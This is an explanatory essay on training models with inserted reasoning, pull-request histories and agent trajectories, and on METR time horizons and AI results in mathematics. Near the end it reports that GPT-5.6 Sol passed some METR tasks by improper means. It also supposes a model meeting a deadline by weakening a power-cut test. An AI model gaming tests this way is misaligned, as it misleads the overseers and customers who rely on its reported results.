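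MATH scores rose for three rounds and beat those of models trained on the raw pages with the same amount of computation. A fourth round helped only after extra training on maths problems. Drawing eight candidates instead of one also helped. GSM8K scores fell from round to round but stayed above those of the models trained on raw pages. Ruan and colleagues suspect that so much mathematical text weakened the model's grasp of ordinary language, which word problems require.

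These results only partly answer the objection about the teacher, because the stronger model still wrote the thoughts that started the process. They also fit the earlier point that computation can make what a text implies easier to learn without adding facts.

The weight doesn't depend on what the author actually thought. As the number of candidates grows, the frequency of each chosen thought approaches the model's own estimate of how often that thought lies behind such text. For the storage program, "adding at the end is fast" would appear often, and "someone once had a bad experience with sorted files" would appear about as often as the model estimates that such experiences decide the choice. The model would have to learn that frequency from projects where people wrote down their reasons.

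Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, made a similar proposal in a 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Patel). He said that people learn from a book by using it as a set of prompts for thinking and for talking with friends, not just by predicting its next word. He wanted pretraining to include "some stage that thinks through the material" and reconciles it with what the model already knows.

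Karpathy also explained why this is difficult. Each of a model's thoughts about a chapter looks reasonable alone, but ten attempts produce nearly the same thoughts, just as ChatGPT seemed to know only about three jokes. He called such output "silently collapsed" and expected a model that kept training on its own output to get much worse. Ruan and colleagues saw improvement over three rounds at their scale, but this doesn't contradict him, because each round returned to the real pages and the procedure favoured thoughts that were not obvious.

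Collapse would be particularly harmful for learning about projects. If a model always explains a choice of layout by speed, each explanation may be plausible, but a million of them would give the impression that teams never choose out of habit, haste or a bad memory. Such a collection would also lack the variety needed to learn how often a team's first choice turns out to be wrong.

### Thoughts in longer documents

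Ruan and colleagues found better scores on maths tests but no improvement in prediction loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actual next token of real text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) later did find an improvement, in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of general web text, for as long as training helped. Its best loss was 3.55, about the same as guessing among 35 equally likely tokens.

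They then had a stronger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, write up to 32 additions to each page, and compared three ways of using the additions.

| Method, with 32 additions per page | Equivalent amount of real text |
|---|---|
| Rewrites of the page, as separate documents | 1.48 times |
| All rewrites of a page joined together, with the original | 1.64 times |
| The original page, with thoughts inserted at 32 points | 1.80 times |

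The figures are estimates of how much more real text the small model would have needed to reach the same loss. Inserting thoughts brought the loss to about 3.34, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. The gains were often larger on long material. The better of the two methods that produce long documents beat separate rewrites by 0.24 on Python code and by 0.08 on Wikipedia articles.

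Kim and colleagues found an improvement in loss where Ruan and colleagues had not, and they don't explain why. They used general web pages instead of mathematics. Their thought writer was given everything before and after each insertion point, while the earlier one was given three passages and the next. They also kept a separate supply of unaltered pages in the training mixture. They did not test which of these differences mattered.

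The long documents may not have taught long-range reasoning. A page with 32 added thoughts of 424 tokens each comes to nearly 15,000 tokens, but the small model processed only 4,096 at a time, so it never processed a typical one whole. The method also helped with documents of at most 621 tokens. Much of its advantage at 32 additions came from longer training, because the added text let the model train on the real pages 32 times instead of 16 before it began to memorise them. When Kim and colleagues held the training settings fixed, the advantage stopped growing with the number of additions.

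The teacher is a bigger concern here, because inserted thoughts may pass on more of its knowledge than rewrites do, as Kim and colleagues accept. According to Patel, who interviewed Karpathy, Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times as much text as the small model had. But Kim and colleagues also trained a student model five times larger with the same teacher and found that it gained more from the additions. If the additions only passed on the teacher's knowledge, a student closer to the teacher should gain less. They also cite an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its own rewrites of a small set of articles. Its accuracy on questions about them rose by 16.6 percent, compared with 3.5 percent at most from rereading the articles. Both results are encouraging, but the second concerned facts the model could check against the articles, and a guess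 about why a team dropped a feature can't be checked that way.

### Training on links between documents

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, recover some of the links between documents that shuffling breaks, without an outside teacher model. They first find pairs of documents in the collection with similar content, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. They then train a model to write one document of a pair from the other. Finally, they use that model to write new documents related to ones in the collection, and train a new model on the real and generated text together.

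In the smallest test, a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 200 billion tokens, with only 10 billion tokens of real text available. When it trained on the real text 20 times, it averaged 47.7 percent on six sets of questions about general knowledge and common sense. With 75 billion generated tokens in the mixture, it averaged 50.0 percent. With 200 billion different tokens, it averaged 53.2 percent, so the generated text provided about 42 percent of the gain from having 20 times as much text. In two larger tests, which used models with 3 and 6 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, the generated text provided 49 and 58 percent of the gain from having much more text.

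This is better evidence than the other two studies provide that a model can learn more from the same text, because no stronger model wrote any of it. But the documents are linked only by topic. Two versions of the storage program's design document would make a good pair, but the model would learn only that such documents resemble each other, not which came first or what happened between them. A developer could instead pair documents from the same project by date and train a model to write the later one from the earlier. Yang and colleagues did not try this, and their questions would not have measured the benefit.

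### Rebuilding the work behind a pull request

Public code histories make it possible to add real steps as well as guessed ones. Seed-Coder's samples start from a single commit message, while *daVinci-Dev* (2026) puts an entire pull request into each sample to show a model how a programmer gets from a reported problem to a finished change. It uses about 10 million pull requests, 6 million from 740,000 Python projects and 4 million from the 10,000 GitHub projects with the most stars. Each sample contains the issue that prompted the change (if there was one), the pull request's description, the full contents of the relevant files, a summary, and then the edits from each commit in date order. The samples from the most popular projects also include reviewers' comments. The collection has 68.6 billion tokens, or about 6,900 per pull request.

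Part of each sample is reconstructed. Qwen3, a model with 235 billion parameters, wrote the summaries and replaced commit messages such as "fix" with fuller ones. The developers identified the relevant files by looking up the ones the programmer ended up changing. As a result, each sample shows a search that goes straight to the right files, followed by a summary of a change that has not yet happened, and omits the many files that the programmer opened and closed along the way.

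The developers also recorded another model, GLM-4.6, working as an agent on tasks from real pull requests. It worked in copies of the projects where it could edit files, run tests and read the error messages. This produced about 74,000 trajectories, which are ordered records of each action and its result, averaging about 42,000 tokens. In three-quarters of them some tests still failed at the end, and the developers kept these for mid-training. Earlier collections of code changes contain very few such failures.

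They mid-trained Qwen2.5, a general model with 72 billion parameters, on this material and then fine-tuned it, which means training it briefly on examples of the exact task. The table shows the share of problems it solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. Kimi-Dev is an earlier open model of the same size whose developers also mid-trained it on pull requests.

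| Material for mid-training | After weak fine-tuning | After strong fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| Kimi-Dev's, about 150 billion tokens | About 46.0% | 56.2% |
| Pull requests, 68.6 billion tokens | 46.4% | 58.2% |
| Pull requests and agent runs | Not tested | 58.5% |

Weak fine-tuning used 110 million tokens of another group's agent runs, and strong fine-tuning used 700 million tokens of GLM-4.6's successful runs. The pull requests added 8.4 points after weak fine-tuning and 1.6 after strong fine-tuning, so they helped more when good examples of an agent at work were scarce.

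The small gain appeared only when mid-training included pull requests from popular projects in many languages. Mid-training on the Python pull requests alone, 41.9 billion tokens, led to 56.5 percent after strong fine-tuning, no better than with no mid-training. The samples from popular projects include reviewers' objections, which might have helped, but they also added 26.7 billion tokens and more varied code. The experiment can't separate these effects.

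The pull requests helped more when the model had no fine-tuning. In that case, mid-training on agent runs alone gave 47.1 percent, and adding the Python pull requests raised this to 54.8. *daVinci-Dev* attributes the gain to the model learning how to work with tools from the runs and learning about many kinds of code from the pull requests.

Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the developers estimate that GitHub has about 300 million pull requests, so training could continue on more data. But more pull requests would not make the tasks longer. The developers used only accepted changes and discarded samples of more than 32,000 tokens. That limit is about a twentieth of the number of tokens Seed-Coder's collection holds for an average project. They tested one family of models on one benchmark and limited each attempt to 100 steps.

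### Histories that an agent reads while it works

A record may also help a model that has never trained on such records, if the model can read it during the task. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, using 453 large code changes made by AI agents. Each change had broken something that worked before, and other agents had to fix it without undoing the rest of the change.

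Each change was a single block of edits with no history, so the researchers had an agent invent one. Their program, RucTangle, has the agent split a change into small commits, usually about eight, each with a message, and checks that the code still runs after every one. It then runs the failing tests at points along the series to find the commit that probably caused the fault. With these histories, the share of changes that Qwen3-Coder-Next repaired rose from 26.9 to 31.3 percent, and Nemotron's share rose from 30.8 to 36.0 percent.

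Histories from two other splitting programs, which didn't identify a suspect commit, helped by only 0.5 to 2 points, so much of the benefit may come from being able to test each stage of the work. If the storage team had combined six commits on the power-cut guarantee into one before publishing, nobody could search the series this way.

Of four more models tested on 150 of the changes, two improved, one stayed at 61.3 percent, and one fell from 75 successful repairs to 73. With a history, all six models fixed the original fault more often, but five also broke other things more often.

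An agent wrote these histories after the fact, so they don't record the order in which the original agent made its edits. They still helped, so an invented history can be useful if it divides the work sensibly. But one repair agent kept reconsidering a correct solution because it conflicted with a misleading commit message.

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, used real records. They had three coding agents complete 113 programming tasks each and kept the full logs, or trajectories. A separate AI reviewer looked for problems in the code, with or without the trajectory. In one task, the coding agent had to add a new way of converting data to a Python library. It wrote in its log that the new method would still follow users' own conversion rules. The reviewer tested that assumption and found it was false. The finished code contained the fault but no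 sign that the agent had considered the question.

The researchers scored the reviewers on how many of 882 known problems they found.

| What the reviewer could read | Share of known problems found |
|---|---|
| The code alone | 23.0% |
| The code and the full trajectory | 25.9% |
| The code and the messages from the trajectory | 29.0% |
| The code and a map of questions, linked to events in the trajectory | 30.4% |

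Reviewers given the full trajectory read only about a tenth of it. Removing the commands and their output helped more than providing everything, as did having them first turn the record into specific questions. A six-month project would leave a record many times longer, so choosing what to read would matter even more.

The comparison favours the trajectories somewhat. The trajectories contain the task description, which the reviewers who had only the code did not receive, so part of the gain may come from knowing what the user had asked for. But almost all of the questions in the maps cited later events in the record, so the description probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The list of known problems came from a model that compared each program with a reference solution. When Luo and colleagues applied a similar procedure to pull requests that people had reviewed, it recovered about 81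 percent of the reviewers' comments.

AI systems that repair software increasingly use records of failed attempts and past changes. In *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 133 studies of these systems and found growing use of project histories and of experience from earlier repairs, but comparatively little use of knowledge about why a program is designed the way it is.

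### When a record contains too much

A trajectory can be poor training data if its decisions depend on information the trained model won't have. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect while collecting agent runs for training. They had the model GLM-5.1 attempt each of 300 software problems five times. The first attempt solved about 58 problems on average, and all five together solved 88, with each additional attempt adding less. Even when all five attempts at a problem failed, they tended to edit the same files.

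In one comparison, Li and colleagues gave the agent a summary of the earlier attempts so that it would know what had gone wrong, then trained a 124-billion-parameter model on the resulting runs. The model scored 2.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, than a model trained on ordinary attempts. The likely reason is that the agent in those runs chose its actions with the help of the summary, which the trained model did not have during the test.

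SWE-Trail keeps the earlier attempts hidden from the agent. In one case, every failed attempt had edited the code and then kept reading without running the tests. When a new attempt reached the same point, the system had the agent propose several next actions from what it already knew, tried two of them briefly in separate copies of the project, and let the agent continue with the one that made more progress. The trained model scored 2.3 points higher than one trained on ordinary attempts on a test covering several programming languages, and 1.6 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. When the researchers ran the same process without the earlier attempts, the agent solved more problems during collection, but the trained model gained only 0.1 points on the multi-language test.

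The gains are small, and the history consists of an agent's own recent attempts at one problem, which is very different from a team's record of its past. But the result suggests a weakness in the other designs, whose added steps contain hindsight. GPT-4o-mini wrote its thoughts after reading the passage they were meant to lead to, and *daVinci-Dev*'s samples summarise a change before showing it. A model trained on such steps may learn to explain why a decision was right but get little practice at deciding when the outcome is unknown.

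Real records can have the same fault. If the storage team's chat shows that it dropped a feature the day after a phone call, a model trained on the chat alone learns only that teams sometimes drop features for no visible reason. A developer who buys an archive would have to look for such gaps and either fill them or leave those decisions out of the training data.

### An experiment at the scale of months

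None of these experiments compares guessed thoughts with the real ones, although the public logs that include a coding agent's reasoning would allow a small comparison. A researcher could hide that reasoning, have a model guess it from the finished code, and then train copies of one model on different versions:

- the code alone
- the code with guessed reasoning
- the code with the reasoning from the log
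- the code with guessed reasoning that belongs to a different program

The last version would show how much the teacher contributes just by writing sensible text about programming. If guessed reasoning worked as well as the original, the loss of so many reasons from public records would matter less than it seems. The model that writes the guesses should be no stronger than the one that learns from them. An agent's written reasoning may differ from a person's, so the result might not apply to human projects.

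Testing whether adding the missing steps helps with projects that last months requires dated records of several hundred projects, including abandoned ones. One copy of a model would train on the projects' finished output, a second on the same output with model-written steps added, and a third on the real records in date order. Each copy would train on the same number of tokens. The test projects would all have to begin after the training records end, so that no copy could have read how they turned out.

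An easy way to score the copies is to show them a test project's record up to a certain date and ask them to predict what happens next, such as whether the team will still be using an index in a month or which planned feature it will drop. One project can supply dozens of such questions, and the later part of its record already contains the answers. If a model has learned about projects, about 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a 70 percent chance should also be correct.

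Running real projects would be a stronger test but far more expensive. If agents succeeded at 20 percent of month-long projects after training on finished output and 30 percent after training on real records, a researcher would need about 290 projects for each copy, or roughly 870 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is 73 years of project time, though the projects could run side by side. The customers and colleagues would have to be real people, or simulations checked against real people.

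The forecasting questions could not replace this test, because a model might correctly predict that someone else's index will never work and still spend three weeks on an unworkable index of its own.

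## Observations of what models can do without such records

Until someone runs an experiment of that size, the best evidence is how well existing models handle increasingly long tasks. These models learned mainly from ordinary text and practice on scored tasks, but their developers disclose little about training, so some may also have learned from private records.

### The length of task a model can finish

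METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by the time a skilled person takes to do them. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 software tasks that a computer could score. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick the program out of a list of four file names. One of the longest is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, which takes a person about eight hours.

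Professionals with an average of five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, spending 2,529 hours on them in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, would then succeed on 80 percent of 22-minute tasks and 12 percent of 18-hour tasks.

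In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein explained why METR measures tasks by how long they take people. Models could already answer Olympiad questions that very few people can solve, yet they struggled with chores only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein wanted a measure that leaves out expertise and comes closer to counting the actions a task requires. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do it about as fast as others multiply two-digit numbers, although the equation seems harder. Rein agreed that the idea was still rough.

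METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't count work as long if it splits into independent pieces. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

That is close to the work of a real project, but a time horizon is different from an effective horizon length. Someone speeding up the trading tool can time it after every change, so feedback arrives within minutes even though the task takes all day. The storage team had no such test for its choice of layout. A model could have a time horizon of six months on METR's tasks without any practice with feedback that takes six months to arrive.

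### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest time horizon among leading models doubled about every 207 days (plausible range 166 to 240) between 2019 and early 2025. Growth has been faster since then.

| Model | Year | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
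| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

In January 2026 Cotra, who proposed the effective horizon length and now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), that guess already seemed much too low. The last row of the table comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

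The figures for 2026 are much less certain than the earlier ones, because METR ran short of difficult tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks then in the suite took people that long. The November update added much longer tasks.

In June METR could not give a firm estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had found improper ways to pass some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

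The human completion times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for this. Errors as large as the usual differences between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, so the growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves.

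If the recent pace continued, the horizon would reach a month of one person's work (167 hours) around mid-2027 and six months (about 1,000 hours) in spring 2028. Kwa and colleagues had projected that it would reach a month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. These dates apply only to self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and much of the storage team's work was not of that kind.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

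Reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks became a major part of training in about 2024. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model of this kind, that September. Rein used METR's trend line to estimate that the horizon was about 30 minutes in spring 2024. It had grown about 900-fold since GPT-2, or nearly ten doublings in a little over five years. By Opus 4.6, less than two years later, it had grown another 24-fold, or four and a half doublings.

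Most of the doublings therefore came before this kind of training, and progress sped up afterward. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But there was no sudden jump when the training changed. Greenblatt had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours.

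Counting doublings may also give too much credit to the early period. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, nearly all of which came after o1.

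The data can't separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning more cleanly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already had some training on human ratings, and later models had better pretraining as well as more reinforcement learning. METR also had to use stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because OpenAI no longer offered the originals. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to measure the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools and limits on computation.

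Kwa and colleagues read the records of 63 failed attempts, which give a hint of what changed. About half were by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and the rest by o1.

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Finished output usually hides the steps where someone noticed that an approach hadn't worked and tried another. If o1 learned to do this from scored practice, as seems likely, a model can learn part of the process without reading about it. o1 was still weak at judging how long to persist, which accounted for half of its failures. The sample is small, though, and o1 was failing at harder tasks than GPT-4.

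### Two predictions about mathematics

Mathematics is a sharper test, because its papers leave out the search for a proof but a computer can check the result. Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity in December 2025 that AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but had so far contributed only modestly to new theorems. Fortnow attributed the modest contribution partly to papers omitting the search, whereas the internet has plenty of text and video on how to solve competition problems.

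One reader of the post doubted that AI needed a record of the search. The reader asked why a machine couldn't explore false leads without one, as people can in their heads, and find its own way of searching instead of observing how people make mistakes and recover.

Two months later, the physics blog 4gravitons made a related argument in *Hypothesis*, using a case in which people found the problem and an OpenAI reasoning model solved it. Physicists who study particle collisions noticed that a quantity most of their colleagues expected to be zero was not. They calculated messy answers for several small numbers of particles, and the model then found a simple formula for any number of particles and proved it.

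According to 4gravitons, new ideas come from shuffling old ones and filtering the results through long experience, and a machine could in principle do both. But scientists don't write down their inspirations, so a model trained on text won't necessarily learn how to do this. If models turn out to be bad at originality, then on this view missing documentation would probably be a better explanation than some inability of machines to create.

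### What happened in 2026

At first the successes were scattered. Rozhon (2025) gave GPT-5 little more than the statements of about 50 open problems and got a few results that seemed nontrivial. In a larger trial, described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Terence Tao and three colleagues tried Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve writes programs and improves them by trial and selection. It slightly improved on the best known answer in 23 cases and matched it in 36. Tao described "a big sea of unreported failures" around AI's successes at the time.

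In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave AI developers a week to solve ten research questions that were unlikely to be in any training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, and three larger results followed.

- **May.** An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946. It concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Asia Times reported a "steady drumbeat" of AI results after it.
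- **August.** OpenAI announced new results on ten open problems.
- **October.** OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The October result concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that gives a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and asks whether all the conditions can hold at once. It refuted the hypothesis that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Many proofs that other problems are hard had relied on this hypothesis. Fortnow, who had called AI's contribution modest ten months earlier, reported the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The proof came with a computer-checked version, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

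*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, reports that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in mathematical papers had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, which weakens the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

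Lists of famous problems are only a rough guide to progress. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR judged that mathematics had probably sped up, but found it hard to say how valuable the extra work was. In some areas, the number of new papers had doubled in less than a year.

Even so, models didn't need published records of failed proofs to prove important theorems. Fortnow's suggestion that machines might have to learn through repeated failure has held up better, since reinforcement learning is a fast way of doing that. The 4gravitons hypothesis is harder to judge, because people had already posed the problems in these counts.

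Quanta Magazine describes a case in which AlphaEvolve came close to finding a new question. Five mathematicians used it to search for arrangements that maximise a certain measure of complexity. Its answers contained many-dimensional cubes that nobody had noticed in fifty years of work on the subject. One of the mathematicians said that a person who had done this would be extremely creative. But AlphaEvolve was not searching for cubes, and the mathematicians were the ones who recognised them.

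### Where the mathematical skill came from

The skill could have come from finished proofs. A model that reads millions of proofs might work out how people find them, much as it learns grammar from sentences. The First Proof results fit this explanation, since the models must have applied general methods instead of recalling answers. But models had been pretrained on published proofs for years before 2026, so this doesn't easily explain why the major results all came at once.

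Scored practice, or reinforcement learning, explains the timing better because it became a major part of training only in about 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where work can be checked automatically.

Private data could also have helped. Quanta Magazine reports that some mathematicians have left universities for OpenAI, Google and smaller AI companies. They could have written out their reasoning, including false starts, for models to read. Developers who buy the archives of closed companies may well pay for such writing too. Outsiders cannot measure how much private data contributed.

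Finally, models may succeed by making a great many attempts. A paper that Backlist quotes reports that one agent solved 9 of 353 open problems left by Erdős (2.5 percent), at a few hundred dollars per problem, and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences (9 percent). The later results seem to depend less on making many attempts. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the ten solutions of August took only about $2,000 worth of tokens. That figure may leave out attempts on problems the model failed to solve.

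Making many attempts works only with a reliable way to recognise a success. If a model has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each try, 300 attempts give it a 95 percent chance of at least one correct proof, which a proof checker will find. Suppose instead that the model writes 300 business plans, of which about 3 are good, and the only check is a judge who accepts 90 percent of good plans and 10 percent of bad ones. On average, the judge accepts 2.7 good plans and about 30 bad ones, so an accepted plan has only an 8 percent chance of being good.

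The explanations lead to different expectations for work that takes months to check.

| Main source of the skill | Expected result on work that takes months to check |
|---|---|
| Finished proofs | Steady gains in any field with a large literature |
| Scored practice | Slow gains, except where skills carry over from checkable work |
| Private data | Gains wherever developers can obtain good records |
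| Many attempts | Little gain, because nobody can tell which attempt succeeded |

Several of these could be true at once, since reinforcement learning itself depends on many attempts and on a pretrained model that already nearly has the skill.

### Tests without an automatic check

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff, who scored the designs, considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

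METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This suggests that some skill carries over from checkable work, or that developers have found ways to train judgement directly. A doubling time for such tasks would be hard to establish, and Matt Putz of METR expects that to remain true.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish the company's own research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person.

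| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success at least roughly doubled in seven months but remained well below what results on METR's tasks would suggest. A model with a horizon of a working week should succeed at well over half of four-hour tasks.

The type of task mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. A programmer can test that code, at least in part, so a lack of quick checks can't fully explain the lower rate. Perhaps writing it depends more on knowing how OpenAI's other systems work.

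In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to continue. The storage team's records mostly left out such decisions.

In a similar test by the research group Epoch, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the organisation. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general ability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

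### Missing knowledge, memory and reliability

All of these tests are much shorter than a six-month project, but they help separate the possible reasons for failure. Lack of memory is unlikely to be why agents fail at half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, since recent models can keep track of a week-long task in METR's suite. Memory may matter much more over several months.

When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it made random mistakes at a steady rate, it would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at almost any task of that length. It seems instead to have lacked something specific that the tasks it always failed required.

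Models often lack knowledge of the particular project they are working on. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore compares a model to a new employee or a freelancer. General training on other companies' projects would not teach a newcomer what METR's maintainers know, although reading METR's own records might.

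Other failures look more like missing process knowledge. Kwa and colleagues scored METR's longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources and conditions that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. The researchers also read the failed attempts and noticed that agents struggled most when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information nobody had given them. Employees work without clear feedback and track down missing information in the first week of a project, but few people write about how they do it.

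Messy tasks may not be a lasting obstacle, though. Models improved at about the same rate on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, with no sign of levelling off. All of those tasks had automatic scoring, so this doesn't show that progress would be as fast on work that nobody can score.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is a different kind of failure. The model had learned to pass tests, and it passed some without doing what the testers wanted. Records of how good teams work might not correct this, because the model may already know what the testers meant. On the storage project, such a model could meet the deadline by weakening the test for power cuts, and the customer wouldn't find out until the power failed.
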